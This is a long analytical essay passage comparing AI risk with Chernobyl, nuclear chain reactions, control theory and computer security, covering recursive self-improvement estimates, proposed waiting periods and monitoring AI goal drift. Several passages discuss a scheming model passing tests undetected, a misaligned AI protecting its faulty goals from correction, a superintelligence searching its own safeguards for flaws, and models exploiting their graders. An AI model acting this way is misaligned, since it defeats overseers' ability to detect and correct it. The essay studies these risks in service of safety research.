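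Chernobyl is therefore a poor example of a surprise causing a disaster despite sound understanding. Castle Bravo, the bomb test in which lithium proved unexpectedly reactive, is a better one. Before Chernobyl, engineers had found that a numerical prediction from their theory was wrong, and the reactors kept running. This history still supports Yudkowsky's argument in another way. Soviet engineers could discover their error years before the accident because they knew from the theory what to measure. AI developers have no theory that predicts how close a model is to dangerous behaviour, so they have no comparable prediction to test.

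Yudkowsky also describes the move from ordinary operation to a safety test as a distribution shift, and this part of the comparison holds up well. According to the IAEA group, one of the main causes was that the operators had brought the reactor to a state that no procedure covered and no independent body had studied. But engineers could have explored this shift safely. They had already measured the rods' effect on this same reactor while starting it up.

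### Knowledge that nobody acted on

The evidence better supports the view that the institutions failed even though the science was adequate. Officials were able to announce the main technical remedies less than a month and a half after the explosion because most of the proposals had been on file for years.

Money and output had usually taken priority over safety. The designers rejected a conventional emergency system, which drops all the rods quickly, partly because the RBMKs supplied so much of the grid's electricity that sudden shutdowns would disrupt it. Soviet rules from 1974 required the designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get approval for it. The designers listed none, although the commission found many. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactors.

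Outsiders had little chance to catch the mistakes. The Soviet Union exported its other main reactor type but kept the RBMK at home, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, so no foreign regulator ever had to approve one. The IAEA group thought a competent independent review would surely have found the design faults. In 1986 it had introduced the term "safety culture" for the habits and rules that make people put safety first. In 1992 it concluded that these were missing throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, from the designers to the regulators.

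This complicates a lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from Fermi's first reactor. They argue on the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that inspectors and official handbooks are little use if nobody understands the chain reaction. That may be true of Chicago in 1942, but in the Soviet Union forty years later several people understood the danger quite well, and an inspector with the power to close a reactor could have acted on what they knew.

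For AI, this reading is not much more comforting than Yudkowsky's. If he is right about the state of the science, AI developers lack the knowledge that the Soviet institutes had, and they could still repeat the institutes' other mistakes. One commenter on his essay argues that they are likely to, because much of the evidence about AI models stays inside the companies that make them, and each company fears that a rival will overtake it if it stops to do more testing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the UK's AI Security Institute published its findings about its own failed test of July 2026, whereas after the Leningrad accident plant operators heard only about a faulty channel.

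### Learning from a reactor that exploded

The other RBMKs did become safer. Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and switched to richer fuel to compensate, which weakened the steam effect. They replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. A new emergency system with 24 extra rods could remove more than two dollars of reactivity in under two and a half seconds. The minimum margin doubled to 30 rods, a control room display showed the margin, and operators could no longer run a reactor steadily below 700 MW.

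The IAEA group relied on Soviet officials' account of these changes. It also warned that the richer fuel would help only if operators didn't use it to run each load for longer, because longer runs would make the steam effect worse again. Even so, reactors of this type stayed in operation, the last one at Chernobyl until December 2000 and several in Russia for much longer.

Other countries made changes as well. Gittus's *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*, a British official's notes from Vienna, records that by August 1986 the IAEA had drafted international schemes for reporting and responding to nuclear accidents.

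Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this kind of learning happens. On the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that when a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can study what went wrong and do better next time. They think a superintelligence would be different because its failure would leave nobody to study it. This difference makes AI the harder case, but it applies only to a failure that kills everyone or permanently removes people's control. People could still investigate an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

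The hopeful view of AI depends on lessons from such lesser failures, and the RBMK's history shows how easily an industry can ignore them. Its engineers had warnings at Leningrad in 1975, at Chernobyl's reactor 1 in 1982, when fuel failed, and at Ignalina in 1983. These led at most to small changes. Soviet officials also failed to act on the American accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which a reactor core partly melted but did very little harm to the public. American regulators and power companies did act on it, making far-reaching changes to training and emergency procedures, which shows that people can learn from a warning before a disaster. Engineers in both countries had the evidence, but in the Soviet Union it did not reach people who were able and willing to change how the reactors ran.

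## Whether AI development can run away like a chain reaction

A chain reaction grows because each fission releases neutrons that cause more fissions. AI research contains a similar loop, since researchers use AI to improve AI. Each advance in AI corresponds to a fission, and the extra research it makes possible corresponds to the neutrons. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, as *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) recounts. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

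### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose that people make one unit of progress by their own efforts, and that every unit of progress leads to r further units because better AI makes research more productive. The first unit produces r more, those produce r² more, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the total is 2, so feedback doubles the effect of the original push. At r = 0.9 the total is 10. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The same sum, with k in place of r, gives the number of neutrons in a uranium pile that is still below critical.

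When r is close to 1, a small error in r makes a large difference to the total. Someone who knew only that r was between 0.8 and 0.95 would have to plan for anything from a fivefold to a twentyfold total.

The formula also leaves out time. At r = 1.1, each round of progress is 10% bigger than the one before, so the size of a round doubles about every seven rounds. That doubling takes under two months if each round takes a week, but more than three and a half years if each takes six months. A reactor goes through thousands of prompt generations per second. AI developers have to run experiments and train new models, and training one from scratch takes months. AI progress could therefore be past its critical point, with r above 1, and still give people years to react.

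Treating r as constant is a simplification. The easiest improvements tend to come first, which lowers r over time. Experiments need computing power, and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't give a company more chips. Some experiments also take a fixed time, however many researchers there are. But r could also rise if AI took over a task that had been holding up all the others.

### Estimates of a software explosion

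The most detailed attempts to quantify this loop come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software could produce an intelligence explosion on existing chips, once AI can do all the work of AI research. They focus on software because sceptics often object that AI can't build better chips fast enough for an explosion.

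Their measure of feedback, written here as R to distinguish it from r, allows for diminishing returns. R is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If R is 0.5, researchers have to double that total twice to double software efficiency once.

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency again, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/R), but the work now goes twice as fast. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/R − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings get faster if R is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

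The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling took a month. It assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work, and that software is far from its physical limits.

| R | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 25 months |
| 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months |

The lowest and highest values of R are the ends of the range in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and 1.2 is the middle. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what would happen from the range alone. The table also shows that the outcome doesn't change abruptly at R = 1. At 0.8 the process would eventually slow down, but software would first become a thousand times more efficient in about two years, which is surely fast enough to be dangerous.

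Davidson and Houlden use a fuller model from the economics of growth, in which new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates and researchers get in each other's way. Besides R, they vary how much full automation speeds up research at the start, from 2 to 32 times, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. After running the model with many combinations of values, they estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates apply only after AI has completely automated AI research, and don't cover when that will happen.

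The compute needed for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model might still slow the process. Eth and Davidson conclude that there may be ways around both limits. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so each round of improvement might shorten the next. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has yet observed research running under the conditions they describe.

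The estimates of R have a similar weakness. They come from comparing past growth in research effort with past improvements in algorithms. People did that research while their supply of chips was growing quickly, but the hypothesis is about AI researchers working with a fixed supply. If the extra chips caused much of the past progress, the estimates are too high. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important factors, and it calls for targeted experiments. A comment there goes further and recommends studying the tasks that AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them, such as its difficulty in learning continually on the job.

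### What the companies report

Google's October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon*, contains one of the few direct assessments of this question. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. According to figures from the safety report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

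These statements conflict less than they appear to. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before, so the project needs 73% of its former time and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. That would be a major contribution, but the overall pace could stay the same if progress was also getting harder. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. An executive explaining a fast run of product launches has some reason to emphasise such help, so the safety report's assessment deserves more weight on acceleration.

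The same arithmetic makes Google's finding less reassuring than it seems. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go at most 20 times as fast, because people would still do the remaining 5%. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times. Most of the acceleration might come only when AI took over the last few tasks, and a company could see little change in its overall pace for years before that.

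Anthropic describes a faster loop than Google does. According to *When AI Builds Itself*, the Anthropic Institute used internal figures in May 2026 to argue that AI was already accelerating AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has as good access to its figures as anyone, but also an interest in how people see its products. The companies may differ in how far they have automated research, or only in what they choose to measure.

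In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict, which fits the evidence.

### A threshold without a gauge

A critical chain reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself, and it becomes prompt critical when it no longer needs them. AI research could have a similar threshold. Some improvements take effect within days, such as better instructions, better tools, or code that gets more out of the same chips. Others require developers to train a new model first. If f is the further progress that one unit of progress produces by the quick routes, and s is the further progress it produces through new models, then the total is r = f + s.

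If r is above 1 but f is below 1, progress can grow without limit, but only as fast as new models arrive. If f alone reaches 1, the loop no longer has to wait for training, which would be the counterpart of prompt criticality. The gap between the two thresholds is tiny in a uranium reactor because over 99% of neutrons are prompt. In AI, most of the large gains have so far depended on training new models, so the gap may be wide. In that case, AI development does not have the narrow margin that makes small errors in a reactor so dangerous.

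But nobody knows f, s or their sum, whereas a reactor engineer can calculate k and check the answer while the pile is still harmless. That is how Fermi knew where the threshold was before he crossed it.

AI companies could try something similar. They could give comparable research teams AI from successive generations, keep the supply of chips the same, and compare how much the teams achieved. A series of such trials might show r rising. The results would be valuable, and much better than counting lines of code, but they would be hard to interpret because the benefits of an improvement may take months to appear and there is no agreed unit of research progress.

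A more fundamental obstacle to extrapolating from such trials is that a new generation of AI may be able to do things that the last one couldn't, whereas the hundredth generation of neutrons splits uranium exactly as the first did. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related contrast with AI on the companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that nuclear weapons do not improve themselves and that engineers know exactly what concentration of fissile material will set off the chain reaction. With AI, the progress that r is supposed to measure can also change r, which may jump when AI masters a task that only people could do before.

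In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares some AI developers to people who heap up uranium bricks in an inhabited city to heat homes, and who decline to speculate about dangers because they have seen none so far. The comparison illustrates well the problem with relying on a clean record alone. It is less fair as evidence about AI, because it assumes a threshold like the one we know exists for uranium. Google's finding of no significant speed-up doesn't show that AI development has such a threshold, or how far away it would be.

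### Correcting a system that drifts

A reactor with k slightly above 1 is safe as long as operators notice the rise and bring k down in time. In engineering, control theory describes such corrections as a loop in which a sensor measures the system's state, a controller compares it with the target, and an actuator moves the system back toward the target. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention in its definition of being in control of AI.

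Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people are too pessimistic about alignment because they neglect feedback. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) describes an imaginary world in which engineers try to hit Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle, without steering it afterwards. Turbulence during the launch throws it millions of kilometres off course, and experts there conclude that nobody can ever reach Mars. Real engineers measure the rocket's course in flight and correct it. Millidge argues that, similarly, developers may not need to give an AI perfect values before it starts to improve itself. They could start with reasonably good values, look for deviations after each round of self-improvement, and correct them by further training or by editing the model.

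Millidge agrees with the pessimists that attempting a perfect launch would be hopeless, but disputes the assumption that people can do nothing afterwards. His hope depends on sensors that detect misalignment, actuators that reliably reduce it, and a feedback loop that works at least as fast as the AI changes. On this view, a system is lost when it drifts faster than people can observe and correct it.

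Suppose a fault in an AI's goals becomes impossible to correct once it is 100 times as large as the smallest fault researchers can detect. If the fault grows by 10% a week, they have about 48 weeks to correct it after it becomes detectable. If it doubles every week, they have less than seven. A team that needs two months to find the cause and retrain the model would succeed in the first case but fail in the second, even with the same tests and methods. This is why Millidge warns that a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable.

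Reacting quickly isn't enough if the sensors measure the wrong thing. Control theorists can prove that stabilizing an unstable system requires a minimum flow of information. In one version of the theorem, given in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026), no controller can keep such a system within bounds if its sensors reveal too little about the unstable part. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses the simplest case as an illustration: a deviation is multiplied by *a* at each step, and the controller needs at least log₂|*a*| bits of information per step. If deviations double, the range of possible states doubles too, and the controller needs one bit per step to halve it again.

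A developer may run thousands of tests a day and still fall short of this minimum, because a test that both an honest model and a scheming model waiting for its chance would pass gives no information about which one the developer has. The theorem shows that counting tests is the wrong way to judge whether there is enough testing, but nobody can use it to calculate how much testing an AI needs, because it is about simple systems with known equations.

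In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants alignment researchers to use formal control theory much more widely. He complains that current methods mostly give evidence about particular models under particular conditions, and few guarantees beyond them. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from the physical hardware to laws and institutions, and asks what people can measure and adjust in each. Engineers already know a lot about controlling the lowest layers. The middle layers, which include training and the model's internal workings, have an enormous number of variables that researchers can only partly observe.

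Perrier illustrates the method with a toy model in which a controller adjusts a network's weights at each step while random noise disturbs them. The controller receives one number, such as a score for harmful output, which is a weighted sum of all the network's weights plus noise. The example shows the difficulty better than the solution, because a network has billions of weights, and they can drift in countless combinations that leave the score unchanged. The toy model also contains nothing that makes deviations grow by themselves, as they would in a runaway.

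Some researchers are trying to build better sensors. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several measures of how far a system's outputs have shifted in meaning, wording and structure into a "Goal Drift Index", and uses it to decide when another cycle of self-improvement would be too risky. On three types of benchmark task, quality improved while the system stayed within its constraints. The paper leaves open whether the index would work against a system trying to fool it. Millidge's proposal assumes that the AI starts out aligned enough to help its controllers, or at least not to work against them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to work against its controllers, so the two sides disagree more about how aligned the AI is at the start of the loop than about the value of feedback.

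### Making time by waiting

Physics determines the delay in a reactor, and operators can't pause the neutrons to give themselves time to think. Millidge points out that AI developers could pause an AI after each round of self-improvement for as long as they needed to test and correct it. This is an advantage over nuclear engineering, if developers are willing to use it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law with five main parts, including a modest speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Amodei doesn't think AI can do this yet but thinks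 it may be able to soon.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and that Amodei has said the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It is more like delayed neutrons, because a control rod reduces k, whereas a wait leaves r roughly unchanged and lengthens the time between generations. If r is above 1, progress will still grow without limit, only more slowly. Like delayed neutrons, a wait works only while the loop depends on the slow route. It does not slow improvements that researchers can make with the models they already have.

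Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI progress might unfold, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
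| 14-day wait for every model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by far less, only 2 to 3 days in the project's model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the progress toward dangerous capabilities continues during those six weeks because Anthropic does not pause its other research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The results are also highly uncertain, as Lifland says of his own.

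Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his proposed wait would fall well short of that. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's earlier plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks that slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes, optimistically, that the process will run through six more generations of Claude, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks.

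Lifland is more positive about the idea, partly because companies would get practice waiting, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

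Control theory suggests another way to judge each wait, which is whether it gives people time to find and correct a fault in the new model before that model helps build the next. A short wait might pass this test even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence. Fourteen days would have been enough to notice the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which users spotted almost at once. But the UK's AI Security Institute took more than two months to publish its replays of the July 2026 hacking incident, although it wasn't working to a fourteen-day deadline. Subtle faults are the most likely to remain after a wait and pass to the next generation.

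### Fast growth and loss of alignment

The most important difference between a reactor and AI development is that a surge of power in a reactor does the damage itself, while a surge in AI capability harms nobody by itself. An AI could become a thousand times better at research and still do what its developers intended. It could also acquire bad goals during an ordinary update that left its abilities unchanged. A value of r above 1 would therefore be evidence of rapid growth, but it would not show whether the AI would stay aligned.

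Connecting them requires an argument about errors. Suppose that each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a fault that people miss and all later generations inherit. The chance that 50 generations pass without such a fault is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, whether they take a year or a century. Speed raises the 1% if it leaves people less time to check each generation. *When AI Builds Itself* accordingly treats the loop's capacity to pass on and compound errors as a more serious danger than its speed.

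Errors might also shrink. Millidge observes that a well-aligned AI would have an incentive to preserve its alignment, so it could help detect and repair small deviations in its successors. This would be negative feedback, as when reactor fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. An AI whose goals had moved far enough from its makers' would have the opposite incentive and might protect the error. Whether the feedback was negative or positive would then depend on the state of the system, as it did at Chernobyl. Nobody has shown that the feedback would change sign for an AI, or measured where it would.

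Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a runaway. He lists speed as one of the difficulties of alignment, but in *Irretrievability* he complains that critics misread the warning about having only one try as a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly. Slow progress could still end in a failure that cannot be corrected, but it would give people more time to find and fix faults.

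## Security against an opponent who searches for flaws

The faults in Mars Observer's valves and the Chernobyl reactor did no harm until circumstances happened to expose them, and nobody was trying to cause either failure. In computer security, an opponent, called an adversary, deliberately looks for circumstances that expose faults. These include edge cases, which are rare inputs or situations that the designers didn't plan for. An adversary may trigger today a fault that would appear by chance only once in a million years.

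### Rare faults and chosen inputs

Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and fails on exactly one value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If testers try a trillion of them at random, their chance of hitting the bad one is about 5 in 100 million. Trying every value would take 585 years at a billion tests a second. The program is very reliable by ordinary standards, but someone who can read the code may notice a line that treats one number differently from all the others, type in that number, and make the program fail on the first attempt.

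An attacker who can't read the code may still succeed if the program's behaviour reveals whether part of a guess is right. Without such hints, guessing a 64-bit number could take up to 2^64 attempts, which is far too many to try. But the number consists of eight bytes, each with 256 possible values. If the program's behaviour reveals when the first byte is right, then the second, and so on, the attacker can simply try each value in turn and needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts.

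Clean test runs put a weaker limit on the failure rate when a situation is more common in use than in testing. An attacker who always sends the bad value makes that value 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times as common as it was in the random tests, so the trillion clean runs no longer put any limit on the failure rate.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky's dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional, describes a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time. The program has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. That is far more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet random inputs arriving at a billion per second wouldn't hit one before the universe ended.

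The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *The Coming AI Hackers* that a typical modern application has hundreds, if not thousands, of faults. The application works well most of the time because its users rarely run into them.

A buffer overflow is the classic example. A program might set aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters, but the programmer forgets to check the length. If 150 characters arrive, the last 50 overwrite the neighbouring memory. An accidental overflow will probably crash the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold information that determines what the program does next, and an adversary can choose the extra characters to take control.

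Programmers have known about buffer overflows for decades. In 1988 a self-spreading program used one to get into computers across the early internet. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2017) list several defences, such as blocking writes outside the allotted space, and give a limitation of most of them. Microsoft was still fixing buffer overflows in May 2026. According to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026), one in Netlogon, a part of Windows that handles logins on company networks, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

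### The security mindset

Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), he recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that a company would post live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to any address a customer wrote on the card. He also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and who wondered who else could have collected it. He contrasts this habit with good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work, and suspects that the security mindset is harder to teach than any technical subject.

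Yudkowsky's dialogue divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is designing a system that depends on fewer assumptions. For example, to protect the passwords on a computer, an ordinary paranoid hides the password file, or encrypts it and hides the key. A better designer has the computer store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on the password they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the design doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

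Part of this skill is taking harmless faults seriously. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, which Yudkowsky quotes, describes companies that sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank details. A company could have foreseen this by thinking hard about where replies might go, but it could also have avoided the problem without foresight by using an address it controlled.

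Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He once suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it had a breakthrough while running overnight, and someone replied that such a rapid gain was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. Developers should build the system to suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that it is safe however fast it improves. More generally, he thinks developers should never run an AI that searches for ways to hurt people and rely on the search finding nothing.

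This is good advice even for someone who thinks alignment will probably be easy, because a design with fewer assumptions has fewer ways to go wrong. Whether AI developers face the same difficulty as security engineers depends on whether anything is searching for flaws in their work.

### Two years of review and sixty hours of search

HAWK shows how much can depend on the effort put into searching for flaws. It is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included the cryptographer Léo Ducas designed it to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for new schemes of this kind in 2022, and HAWK reached the third round of the selection after two years of expert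 review.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The one researcher who supervised was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped the model keep track of its ideas. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

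HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in this lattice that nobody had used before. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover the key by solving a standard problem, finding the shortest step between two grid points, in a lattice of only n/2 + 1 dimensions. For the smallest version of HAWK, n is 256, so this lattice has 129 dimensions. Because the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the new attack on this version takes only about 2³⁸ steps, 67 million times fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁴ that cryptographers had thought necessary. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a large server. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 28,000 years.

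HAWK's designers had published the smallest version for people to practice attacking. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break, though they offer far less security than the designers believed. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

The attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that a symmetry of this kind would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) concludes that the model applied the known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Several copies of the model worked together, and they nearly missed the attack. The first to consider the idea rejected it as infeasible, and another later made it work.

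So the experts knew enough to find the flaw but had not searched hard enough. When a design survives a review, that is evidence only against flaws the reviewers could have found with the effort they made. A later opponent may find it easy to search much harder.

Greater effort doesn't always succeed, though, and some defences have so far held against very capable opponents. Anthropic spent a similar sum on AES, the cipher that protects most of the world's encrypted data and has withstood 25 years of attempts to break it. The model kept reporting that there was nothing to find, and its supervisor had to tell it to keep trying. It eventually improved the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. Even that attack would need about 2⁸⁹ operations, far beyond any computer, and the full cipher was unaffected.

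HAWK is also easier to test safely than a superintelligence, because a signature scheme is mathematically the same before and after people start to use it. Reviewers can therefore attack the actual scheme as hard as they can without hurting anyone, and NIST publishes its candidates for that purpose. Another candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Alignment researchers can also attack their own methods, but only on AIs too weak to take over.

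### A hundred thousand flaws

AI is also finding ordinary software flaws in very large numbers. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count put the total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI.

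The share of these flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has stayed at about 1.4%. The share is similar for flaws that people found with AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 of them, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

Even if attackers use only a small share of all flaws, a company with many flaws can be likely to have at least one that they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's computers contain 200 of the year's flaws, and that each independently has a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use. The chance that attackers use none of the 200 would be 0.986²⁰⁰, or about 6%. The defenders have to deal with every flaw that matters because an attacker needs only one that works.

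Because the total is growing, a steady share also means more exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Such counts depend heavily on definitions, and CyberScoop reported that VulnCheck's figure for 2025 was 422. Releasing a repair may help attackers as well as users. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a repair, work out what the flaw was, and attack people who haven't installed the repair yet.

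The 1.4% figure depends on the attackers as much as on the flaws. Criminals and spies have limited time, and they stop looking once they have a way in. An opponent with far more time and skill might be able to use a much higher share of the flaws, and nobody can infer that share from what human attackers have done.

### Whether an AI would be the adversary

AI safeguards could face two kinds of adversary. The first is people, who already look for ways around the safeguards of released models and often succeed. Developers respond with repairs, which other people then try to get around. This is an ordinary security problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as Kraus summarises it, is concerned with a second adversary, a superintelligence that might look for edge cases in its own safeguards.

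Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison between computer security and AI alignment in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that get through. But he considers a training technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because the training procedure will not adapt to defeat it.

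He is right about the training procedure, but the figure of 99% could mean either that the finished AI has a 99% chance of having good values or that it behaves well in 99% of situations. In the first case, launching one such AI carries a 1% risk, which no adversary can increase. In the second, the risk depends on how often the other 1% of situations come up. Users may steer towards those situations, and so may the AI, if its goals give it a reason to. Tests mostly measure behaviour, so developers are more likely to have a figure of the second kind.

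Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argues that it can't interfere with developers' decisions about how to train it because it doesn't exist yet. He would rather aim for methods that don't create a hostile intelligence than methods that could withstand one, and he notes that Yudkowsky shares this goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

An AI that doesn't want to defeat its safeguards isn't looking for flaws in them. The security analogy therefore applies only if alignment has already failed, at least in part, so using it as a reason to expect that failure is circular. In Bartha's terms, security is hard because an intelligent opponent wants the defence to fail, and whether AI alignment is hard for the same reason is the point in dispute. The analogy does support the claim that if developers fail to align a superintelligence, they shouldn't count on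 safeguards to contain it, because people have a poor record of building defences without flaws.

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue contains a reply to this. When the philanthropist says that security is hard because of the adversary, the security professional says this is almost right, but that what matters is the "optimization". A system ends up in strange states much more often when some process is selecting for them, even if that process isn't hostile. In the 64-bit example, a simple program that follows the hints finds the bad value in at most 2,048 steps.

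Training is a process of this sort, because it keeps moving a model towards whatever earns a higher score. Developers intend the score to measure good work, but if some bad work also scores well and is easier to reach, training will tend to find it. This can happen without anyone being hostile, so the reply doesn't assume misalignment in order to prove it. Researchers can test its prediction that capable models will exploit flaws in how people score them.

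### Models that exploit their graders

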